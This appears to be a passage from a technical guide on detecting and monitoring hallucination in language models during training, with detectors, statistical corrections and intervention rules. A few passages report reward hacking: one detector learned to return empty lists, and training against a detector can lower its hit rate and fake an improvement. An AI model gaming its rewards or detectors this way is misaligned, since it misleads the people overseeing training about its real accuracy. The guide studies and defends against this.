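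Fetching documents in advance can also cause the detector to miss errors. The saved pages match an earlier answer to the prompt, so they may contain nothing that could contradict a rollout about a different aspect of the subject. Chen, Asai and colleagues accept that they may miss some evidence this way. The single verdict also doesn't measure factual precision or show where the error is. A longer response is more likely to fail, even if the share of false claims stays the same. Both Chen groups used their detectors as training rewards, with different side effects.

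### Looking up citations and links

A program can check some claims by looking them up, without a judge. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes an open-source tool that searches for a reference in three scholarly databases, CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Goyal's Stanford student project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, adapted the tool for use during training.

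Goyal's verifier first checks whether it has already looked up the reference, since rollouts for the same prompt often repeat citations. If the reference includes a DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication), the verifier retrieves the record from CrossRef and compares the titles. If there is no DOI, or the DOI fails, it searches CrossRef and OpenAlex by title and author. Each candidate gets a score out of 100, based mostly on title similarity, with a bonus of up to 40 points for the year. A reference counts as real if its best match has a title similarity above 70 and a total score of at least 70. A perfect title match contributes about 67 points and the right year another 40, so a reference with the right title and year can pass even if its authors are invented.

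On a test set of 47 references, the verifier accepted no fakes and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. It accepted 35 references, so at most 12 were fake. A verifier that misses one fake in five would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time, so this test doesn't show that the verifier catches every fake.

Similar tools did much worse in an independent test. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 were fabricated or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. CheckIfExist caught 31 and flagged 34. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 faulty references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDF files, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. A training team avoids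 the PDF problem because its model outputs plain text, which may partly explain Goyal's much lower false-alarm rate.

An easy way to measure a citation checker's false-alarm rate is to run it on references written before chatbots existed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) did this on a very large scale, treating the steady share of unmatched references up to late 2022 as its pipeline's error. It matched 95.1% of references against a local copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A local copy would also suit training, where limits on online queries can hold up a run. Goyal dropped Semantic Scholar because of such limits, after finding that it changed none of the 47 verdicts.

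Web links allow a similar check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, request each page and, if it does not load, look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If a copy exists, the link is stale; otherwise, it was probably invented. By this test, 3–13% of the links from ten models and research agents were invented. Many sites block automated visitors, so in a later experiment 10–20% of links remained unclassified. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. Counting every failed request as a hallucination would produce many false alarms.

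None of these tools checks whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, so a real but irrelevant paper passes. On one niche question, Goyal's trained model cited famous papers on other subjects. Checking support requires a judge that reads the source.

### Comparing repeated samples

A detector can also work without any evidence, by asking the model the same question several times. A model that knows a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing often gives different answers. Semantic entropy measures this spread across meanings instead of wordings. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute

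H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If four of five answers say that a bank's profit rose and one says that it fell, H is 0.50. If all five agree, H is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday give 1.10, the maximum for three answers. The team then chooses a threshold above which the detector flags the answer.

SelfCheckGPT (2023) applies the same idea to longer responses. It compares each sentence of a response with several other responses to the same prompt and marks the sentence as suspect if the others do not support it. For semantic entropy, Pesaranghader and Li recommend splitting a long answer into single facts and sampling separately for each, which multiplies the computation needed.

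For short answers, this detector needs unusually little extra computation under GRPO, because the training program has already sampled a group of rollouts for every prompt and only has to group them by meaning. That grouping can introduce errors. Pesaranghader and Li group answers by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), which may be very similar for two sentences that differ only in a date. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, also affects H, so a team should keep it fixed between checkpoints.

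The serious weakness of repeated sampling is that it misses errors the model makes every time. A common misconception or a firmly learned false date has an entropy of zero. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since it tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, which would lower entropy whether those answers were true or false. Repeated sampling is better at finding guesses than falsehoods, so it cannot be the only detector in a training run.

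### Marking the hallucinated passages

When the evidence is a supplied document, a team can train a model to mark the exact passages in a response that the document does not support. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. The detector reads the source and the response, reasons about them, and lists the unsupported passages. Its precision is the share of flagged text that people had also marked, and its recall is the share of marked text that it flagged.

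| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.0% | 71.2% | 42.2% |
| o3, prompted | 43.2% | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| 14B model, supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| 14B model, reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 56.1% | 58.3% |

A small specialised model outperformed much larger general ones, and a team can run it on its own hardware without searches. But it missed 44% of the hallucinated text, and people had not marked 39% of the text it flagged. Finding the exact boundaries of a hallucination is harder than deciding whether a response contains an error, so these figures are not comparable with the agreement rates of judges. The detector also cannot catch a false statement that appears in the source.

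Training this detector also led to reward hacking. The reward was the F1 score for each response, with a full point for returning an empty list when the response contained no hallucinations. An empty list is easier to get exactly right than a list of passages, so empty lists received higher advantages on average, and recall fell as training went on. Su and colleagues responded by halving the advantages for responses without hallucinations. Halving the rewards for these responses would not have helped, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so halving every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. In the 7B version, halving the advantages raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%.

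### How often judges agree with people

Most of these detectors use a judge model at some step, so their accuracy depends on how well the judge matches careful human checking. Two further tests of judges used harder material than short answers. *DocScope* (2026) tested them on factual consistency in answers about long documents. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages, and the paper tested judges on 1,738 of the claims.

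| What the judge assessed | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, with a reference answer | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.8% |
| Answers about common misconceptions | GPT-5-mini | 95.3% |
| Facts in answers about long documents | GPT-5.4 | 90.8% |
| Claims from chatbot answers, with the source page | Sonnet 5 | 74.6% |
| Claims from chatbot answers, with the source page | GPT-5.1 | 74.1% |

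Some of the drop at the bottom of the table arises because Niwa and colleagues used three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), while most of the other tests used two. Their other results are still reason for caution. GPT-5.1's score, averaged over the three labels, was 0.55 with no evidence, 0.77 with the deciding passage and 0.70 when it had to find that passage among up to ten pages. Sonnet 5 was right on 77.0% of supplementary claims but only 67.0% of the claims that directly answered the question, which matter most to a user.

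Extra context can also make a judge less accurate. The four open models in the test, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, became much less accurate when the prompt included the question and the full answer as well as the claim. LLM-jp-4, for example, labelled 54% of claims as supported without this context and 93% with it, although the prompt told it to judge only the claim. A judge that checks a whole response in one pass always has the full answer in its prompt, so a team that wants to use a small judge this way should first test it on responses with known errors.

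A detector's measured accuracy also depends on which human annotator it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 missed only one of the 46 claims one annotator considered unsupported. But it flagged 12 claims another annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to overstatement. The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the claims they both labelled, so no judge could have matched both perfectly.

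A more expensive judge is not always better. In *DocScope*, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 90.8% of the time at 1.6 cents per question, while GPT-5.5 agreed 90.7% of the time at 3.2 cents. At 1.6 cents per answer, grading 64 rollouts for each of 1,000 questions would cost about $1,000.

### Correcting the rate for detector error

An imperfect detector gives a distorted hallucination rate, but the distortion follows a simple formula:

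measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 31% of the model's answers when 30% are hallucinated (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). If training lowers the true hallucination rate to 10%, the detector flags 17%. The measured rate falls by only 14 points while the true rate falls by 20, because false alarms make up a growing share of the flagged answers as the model improves. At the second checkpoint, they account for 9 of the 17 points, so penalising flagged answers would penalise true answers more often than false ones.

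The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the true rate stays at 30%, but the model's errors shift towards kinds that the detector misses, and the hit rate drops to 50%. The reading then falls from 31% to 22%, although the model has not improved.

If the team knows the two error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

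A reading of 31% corrects to 0.21/0.70, or 30%, and a reading of 17% corrects to 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). When there are no false alarms, the correction is the reading divided by the hit rate.

A human-labelled sample supplies the error rates. Suppose people check 200 answers and find 60 hallucinated and 140 sound. If the detector flagged 48 of the 60, its hit rate is 80%, and if it flagged 14 of the 140, its false-alarm rate is 10%. These are only estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance, which in the terms used here is

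variance = [m(1 − m)/n + r²h(1 − h)/n_false + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/n_true] / (h − f)²

where m is the measured rate on n answers, r the corrected rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, and n_false and n_true are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in the labelled sample. With 1,000 answers in the main test and the 200 labels above, the corrected rate is 30% give or take about 8 points. Testing more answers without labelling more of them would help only a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. The denominator shows why a weak detector is hard to rescue: as the hit rate approaches the false-alarm rate, the uncertainty grows without limit.

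How a team samples claims matters as much as how many it checks. Researchers often check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged claims, as *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* did. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 claims. People check 50 flagged claims and find 40 false, then check 50 unflagged claims and find 2 false. The detector seems to have caught 40 of 42 false claims, or 95%. But each flagged claim in the sample represents 2 claims, and each unflagged one represents 18. The detector therefore caught an estimated 80 false claims and missed 36, so it caught only 69%. Weighting the counts in this way or sampling at random from all the claims avoids the problem.

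Correcting the total does not correct the individual labels. In *LLMpedia*, the judge placed 33 claims in each of its three classes, while the human experts' totals were 37, 24 and 38. The totals were within nine of each other in every class partly because some of the disagreements cancelled out. Individual labelling errors are tolerable for monitoring, but a reward uses the label of each rollout, where errors do not cancel in this way.

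A team that compares checkpoints by reusing the judge's error rates from one labelled sample can reach the wrong conclusion. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on new data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can fail badly when this condition does not hold. With Mistral Large judging answers to the same biology questions, the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one such comparison, sharing error rates between the two models made the better model look worse with high confidence.

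Checkpoints from one run resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but training against a detector rewards the model for lowering the detector's hit rate. In the example where the hit rate drops to 50%, correcting the 22% reading with the old error rates gives 17%. The correction makes the false improvement look larger, with a drop from 30% to 17% instead of from 31% to 22%.

Fiedler therefore recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model. In his simulations, a method called PPI++ was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It starts from the human labels and uses the detector only to adjust them:

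true rate = human-labelled rate in the sample + λ × (detector's rate on all answers − detector's rate on the sample)

The team chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the detector starts missing more errors, it does so in both the labelled sample and the full set, so the change largely cancels out. The team needs a new labelled sample for every checkpoint it wants to measure this way. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for professional fact-checking, so at that rate a sample of 200 claims would cost about $1,500.

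## Running the monitor during training

A single hallucination rate describes one checkpoint. To find out whether training is making the model better or worse, a team has to repeat the measurement under the same conditions and decide beforehand which changes will make it intervene. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix a set of test prompts that the training data does not contain.
2. Measure the starting model.
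3. Choose how often to test checkpoints.
4. Keep the sampling settings and the detector version the same throughout.
5. Log the hallucination metrics beside the guardrail metrics.
6. Set rules for raising an alarm, pausing, rolling back and stopping.

### Why training loss is not enough

The training loss does not reliably show whether hallucination has settled, so it cannot replace a separate monitor. In *Hallucination Detox*, Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024) tested 16 Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints each. Pythia is a family of open models with public checkpoints from the whole of pre-training. The tests included SelfCheckGPT, question answering and summarisation. Scores kept oscillating up to the last checkpoint, even where the loss had converged. The best exact-match scores on questions came from earlier checkpoints, and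 the larger models were hardly more self-consistent than the small ones.

The study gives no sampling error for these oscillations, so some of them may be measurement noise. SelfCheckGPT also measures consistency, not truth.

To damp the oscillations, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues developed a training method called Sensitivity Dropout. It represents each text by a vector of activations from the model's second-to-last layer. For each component i of this vector, the program computes

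V_i = Var(e_i) × Σ |e_i(t) − e_i(t−1)|

where e_i(t) is the component's value at checkpoint t and the sum runs over recent checkpoints. The program switches off the 20% of components with the highest V for the next three checkpoints, then repeats the calculation. It also tracks how much the activations differ between repeated answers to the same prompt, as a sign of guessing.

The results were mixed. The researchers continued training Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia-based text with and without Sensitivity Dropout. The model's FActScore was 0.44 with the method and 0.39 without it, but its accuracy on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, was 0.74 either way. After training on medical questions with Sensitivity Dropout, the model scored 0.42 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, much lower than the 0.64 it scored after normal training. The paper nevertheless describes the method as leaving other skills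 intact.

Later work supports parts of the oscillation finding with other measures. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. The benchmark tests general skill, so this result shows only that scores can still move late in pre-training. The movement can be larger in reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some checkpoints perform poorly even when nearby ones do well, and that the training reward can favour checkpoints that later perform poorly, so the reward, like the loss, is a poor substitute for a monitor.

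Two experiments with small models suggest why the loss can mislead. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on biographies of invented people and tested them on invented people who were not in the training data. As soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about the others. The training loss does not measure these errors, because it covers only the people in the training data. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) studied path compression, in which a model skips intermediate links in a chain of relations. The share of uncompressed paths peaked early in training, when the training and validation losses were already fairly low.

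### Building the prompt set

The prompts should cover at least four situations, because a change in training can help in one and do harm in another.

| Prompts | How to choose them | Problem they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Questions the starting model answers correctly every time | Lost knowledge or needless abstention |
| Rare facts | Questions it answers correctly sometimes or never | Guessing |
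| Unanswerable questions | Invented people, works or events | Fabrication |
| Document-based questions | Passages that contain the answer, omit it or contradict common knowledge | Ungrounded claims |

The team should report each group separately. If hallucination falls by 10 points on unanswerable questions and rises by 10 on known facts, the average over two groups of equal size does not change.

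A model's accuracy on known facts can seem to fall even if the model is unchanged, because of how those facts were selected. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly. It will get four attempts out of four right 41% of the time, and the question will then enter the set as a known fact. On the next test, the model still has only an 80% chance of answering it correctly. To avoid this apparent drop, the team should discard the answers it used for selection and measure the starting model again.

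Chen, Asai and colleagues' study of binary rewards provides a useful evaluation method for short questions. They used PopQA, which covers people, places and works, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For both datasets, they told the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain in one prompt and required a best guess in another. If abstention rises but accuracy under the second prompt holds steady, training has made the model more cautious without reducing its knowledge. They also tested longer answers, including biographies.

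A monitor that uses only held-out prompts can miss false statements that the model learns from its own training answers. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. The reasoning before a correct answer often contained false statements, and the reward reinforced them along with the answer. The researchers turned these statements into multiple-choice questions and tested the models at eight evenly spaced checkpoints. After the update that reinforced a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points.

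Choosing a false statement from a list differs from writing it unprompted, but the probability of generating the reinforced statements also jumped after the update and stayed higher. A team that uses reinforcement learning should therefore add a second, smaller set of questions about false statements found in rewarded rollouts, and keep those results separate from the held-out rates.

### Measuring the starting model

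All later comparisons depend on the starting measurement, so it deserves the most effort. The team should test the starting model at least twice with the same prompts and settings. Any difference between the runs comes from random sampling, since the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, along with cases where the model is known to have changed, to check that its method can detect a real difference. A training team could create similar cases by mixing a known number of false answers into the model's outputs.

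Two runs of the same model can give very different results. If the chance of a hallucination varies evenly across the prompts, from 0% on the easiest to 100% on the hardest, a third of the prompts will get different labels in the two runs. With 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the difference between the two measured hallucination rates is 1.8 percentage points.

Lowering the sampling temperature to zero would make the answers more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. Doing so can change the average score and make the results depend more on which questions the team chose. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always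 right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It is better to keep the temperature users will have and sample several answers per prompt.

The system prompt, the maximum answer length and the abstention instruction should also stay fixed. If the detector searches the web, the team should save the search results, or at least recheck old answers periodically, because changes to web pages can alter the measured rate. If the team has to replace the detector during a run, it should rescore the saved answers from every earlier checkpoint with the new version. The team also needs a reliable record of which checkpoint produced each answer. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training DeepSeek-V4 models, warns that a model server's name does not identify the version running on it, and recommends storing the version's identity with the weights.

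### How often to test

The interval between tests limits how much training a team can lose when something goes wrong, and determines whether the team can see when a change happened. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) trained a model that interprets satellite and aerial images to revise its answers, using a reward that included a hallucination detector. The hallucination rate in the model's final answers fell from about 85–90% to below 10%, and the reward for avoiding hallucinations rose fastest between about steps 550 and 650. A team testing every 500 steps would have seen one large drop between steps 500 and 1,000 and had no checkpoint from the middle of it to examine.

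Frequent testing need not slow training. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks on separate machines while pre-training of their Polish language model continued. This let them find problems without waiting for a full pass through the data. In their experience, a decline in benchmark scores usually indicated a problem with the dataset and was rarely reversible, which is a good reason to test early.

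The cost of monitoring depends mainly on the detector. The GPT-5.4 judge in *DocScope* costs 1.6 cents per answer. At that price, one test of 1,000 short answers costs $16, and 20 tests cost $320. Sampling four answers per prompt would raise the total to $1,280. For expensive claim-by-claim checks, a team can use a small test set at every checkpoint and the full set at every fifth checkpoint and after any change to the data, the reward or the learning rate.

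### What to log

The log should record the raw counts separately for each prompt group, alongside the guardrail metrics. During reinforcement learning, it should also show the hallucination rates from the training and evaluation detectors. If only the training detector's rate falls, the cause may be reward hacking.

A team can choose its guardrail benchmarks partly by how steady their scores are. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a report on a small Hindi model, measured how much each benchmark's score changed between successive checkpoints and how closely it tracked training progress. The developers dropped benchmarks that were noisy or did not track progress. The second criterion suits skills that should improve with training, but not hallucination, which can actually get worse.

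Smoother measures can supplement the labels. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0. For factual questions, a team could similarly track the probabilities of a correct answer and a common false one. This needs no detector and may show a gradual shift before any labels change. However, it tests only the wordings the team has chosen, so it cannot replace sampling the model's own answers.

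### How much a rate can change by chance

If the prompts are independent, the standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 prompts and a hallucination rate of 30%, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about ±2.8 points. If a team tests two checkpoints on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the margin for the difference between them is about ±4 points, so a fall from 30% to 27% could easily be chance.

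Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts gives a more precise comparison, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only the prompts whose labels change affect the result. If b prompts get worse and c get better, then

change in rate = (b − c)/n

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 prompts get worse and 40 get better. The rate rises by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. This result is borderline, since an exact test gives a 5.7% probability of a split at least this uneven by chance. If 160 prompts got worse and 140 got better, the rate would also rise by 2 points, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and the result would be weak evidence of a real change.

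The same reasoning gives the number of prompts a team needs. To detect a change of size δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, Miller's formula for paired comparisons reduces to

n ≈ 7.85 × d/δ²

where d is the share of prompts whose labels change between the checkpoints.

| Share of prompts that change | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
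| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 630 |
| 30% | 5,890 | 2,620 | 940 |

The two runs of the starting model give a first estimate of d. If those runs aren't available, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that, for many benchmarks, the variance of a paired comparison is close to p(1 − p). At a hallucination rate of 30%, this corresponds to 21% of prompts changing. A set of 1,000 prompts can therefore reliably detect a change of about 4 points. If the team splits the set into four equal groups, it can reliably detect only a change of about 8 points in each. To detect a 3-point change within each group, the team should plan on about 1,800 prompts per group.

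These figures assume one answer per prompt. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, sampling two answers per prompt reduces the variance of a measured rate by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are sampled, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts.

A smooth training curve can hide this remaining variance. Wang points out that a curve drawn from the same questions at every checkpoint shows only the noise in the answers. If a model always gave the same answer to each question, its curve could be steady and still give the wrong rate for questions outside the set.

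Averaging results across neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise in the answers. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. But averaging delays detection. If the hallucination rate suddenly jumps by 10 points, a five-checkpoint average rises by only 2 points at the first test after the jump. A team should therefore use averages to judge slow trends and single checkpoints to catch sudden failures.

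Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the links between questions on the same passage made the standard error three times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The same problem affects several questions about one document, paraphrases of one question and claims from one long answer. In these cases, the team should calculate the standard error by resampling whole documents, questions or answers.

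Real errors are probably larger still. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If a standard error is half its true size, a change of two apparent standard errors is only one true standard error. Uncertainty about the detector's own error rates increases the total error further. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

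### Repeated tests and false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a monitor runs many tests. If a model does not change at all and a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the team tests four prompt groups at each of the 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%, assuming the tests are independent. In practice they are not, because they compare every checkpoint with the same starting measurement. If the starting model scored too well by chance, all the later checkpoints will tend to look worse. This is another reason to measure the starting model several times.

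One remedy is a stricter threshold. With 20 tests, a significance level of 0.25% for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. An alarm then requires a change of about three standard errors instead of two, so the team needs nearly twice as many prompts to detect the same change.

Another remedy, which requires less testing, is to retest only the checkpoints that raise an alarm. The retest should use new prompts, because an unrepresentative set could cause the same false alarm twice. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, both will give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, which amounts to about a 5% chance of at least one over 20 checkpoints. The team could instead wait for the next checkpoint to confirm the problem, but training would continue in the meantime. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a study of models that train on their own outputs, requiring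 two consecutive bad rounds delayed stopping by one checkpoint.

### Rules for intervening

The team should write its rules before training starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points for a run with about 20 tests.

| Action | When | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The main hallucination measure is two standard errors worse than at the start, or a guardrail metric is | Retests on new prompts and reads the answers whose labels changed |
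| Pause | The retest confirms the change, or the first test shows three standard errors | Stops updating the weights and looks for the cause |
| Rollback | People who check the answers agree that the model has become worse by more than the agreed limit | Returns to the last checkpoint that passed and changes the data, reward or settings before continuing |
| Stop | The main measure has stopped improving over several tests, or further gains would break a guardrail limit | Keeps the best checkpoint that meets every limit |

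The monitor needs separate limits for statistical significance and practical importance. With enough prompts, a rise of half a point can be statistically clear but too small to justify abandoning a week of training. A small test may fail to detect serious damage. HumanEval, a common coding test, has 164 problems, and Wang estimates that an ordinary paired comparison on it can establish only differences of about 8 points or more. Finding no significant fall therefore does not show that coding skill is intact.

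The monitor should also raise an alarm when the measured hallucination rate drops unexpectedly. If the rate halves between two checkpoints, the team should check whether the model has become more truthful or has started giving very short answers, abstaining on everything or making errors that the detector misses.

A stopping rule also has to allow for temporary setbacks. In the remote-sensing run, the average reward fell from about 0.49 to 0.45 over the first 200 steps before rising to about 0.9. A rule that stopped at the first decline would have ended the run before the reward improved. A separate reason to stop supervised fine-tuning early is to avoid teaching the model unfamiliar facts.

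### What teams have done in practice

Published monitoring rules often cover general skills and leave hallucination out.

| Training run | What the team monitored | How it used the results | Was hallucination part of the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Ten benchmarks of general ability | Stopped if any fell by more than 10% | No, the team measured it separately on four test sets |
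| *SLAI T-Rex* | Loss, training stability, perplexity and code quality, every 500 steps | Engineers inspected a dashboard | No |
| Ociepa and colleagues | Polish and English benchmark suites at regular checkpoints | Looked for early signs of data problems | No |
| *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* | Hallucination rate, accuracy and rewards | Reported the curves | Yes |

The rule that Chen, Asai and colleagues used is easy to copy, but its strictness varies between benchmarks. Their 8-billion-parameter starting model scored 54.7 on AlpacaEval and 18.7 on ArenaHard, two tests of general helpfulness. If the 10% limit is relative to the starting score, the model could lose 5.5 points on the first but only 1.9 on the second. Ten benchmarks also give ten chances of a false alarm at every checkpoint. The rule did not include the hallucination rate, so training could have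 continued even if hallucination had risen while general skills held steady. A team can address these problems by adding the main hallucination measure to the list and setting each limit in points, based on how noisy the benchmark is.

The *SLAI T-Rex* dashboard included code quality on 200 Python problems and the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, on a fixed general collection. Engineers decided how to respond to any decline, for instance by pausing to inspect recent data. Human judgement suits unfamiliar problems, but it depends on someone looking at the dashboard. Using automatic alarms but letting people decide whether to roll back would allow a quick response and give some protection against false alarms.

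### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

The checkpoint with the lowest measured hallucination rate owes that result partly to chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 30%, and a team tests each on a different set of 1,000 prompts. The lowest measured rate will be about 27.3% on average, so chance alone produces an apparent improvement of 2.7 points. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this effect but does not remove it.

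The simplest protection is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its rate on another. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) tested checkpoints every 25 iterations on a development set, Dev-150, chose the one from iteration 100, and then ran the final evaluation on a separate set, Final-945. If a team has too few prompts for two sets, it can split them at random many times, choosing on one half and measuring on the other. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this 200 times with 100 prompts. The rates on the unused halves were within 0.3 points of the rates on the full set, so selection had barely inflated the results in that case.

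## Reducing hallucination in pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

Monitoring may show that a model hallucinates more as supervised fine-tuning goes on, but the cross-entropy loss cannot penalise the false statements directly, because it depends only on the probability of the demonstrated answer. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Where is Benedict located?", whose correct answer is Hubbard County. If a model gives that answer a probability of 1%, the loss is the same whether the other 99% is on "Louisiana" or on "I don't know".

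A team can change what a model learns from by selecting, relabelling or reweighting training examples, or by ranking pairs of answers so that the more truthful one becomes more probable.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Gekhman and colleagues tested the common suspicion that demonstrations containing new facts teach a model to make things up. To find out which facts were new to the model, they asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. Their method, SliCK, uses these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

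| Category | Test | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training. It never abstained, so any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers.

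The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on a development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. When half the examples were Unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had learned all the examples. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy in runs that stopped early, but it prevented most of the decline in long runs.

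A linear regression fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the shares of the dataset made up of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning all the Unknown examples in a half-Unknown dataset should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the observed fall. Accuracy also fell on seven relations that the training data did not cover, with smaller coefficients (3.2 and −3.0).

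Early stopping is therefore the easiest protection. The team must base the stopping point on accuracy on held-out questions, not on training loss. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of tasks if performance on them peaks at different times.

Training on less familiar facts worked better than keeping only the most familiar ones. A model trained on MaybeKnown examples reached 43.6% accuracy and lost almost none of it in a long training run, while one trained on HighlyKnown examples alone reached 40.5%. Training on Unknown examples alone for 50 epochs did the most damage. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

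### Why unfamiliar examples do harm

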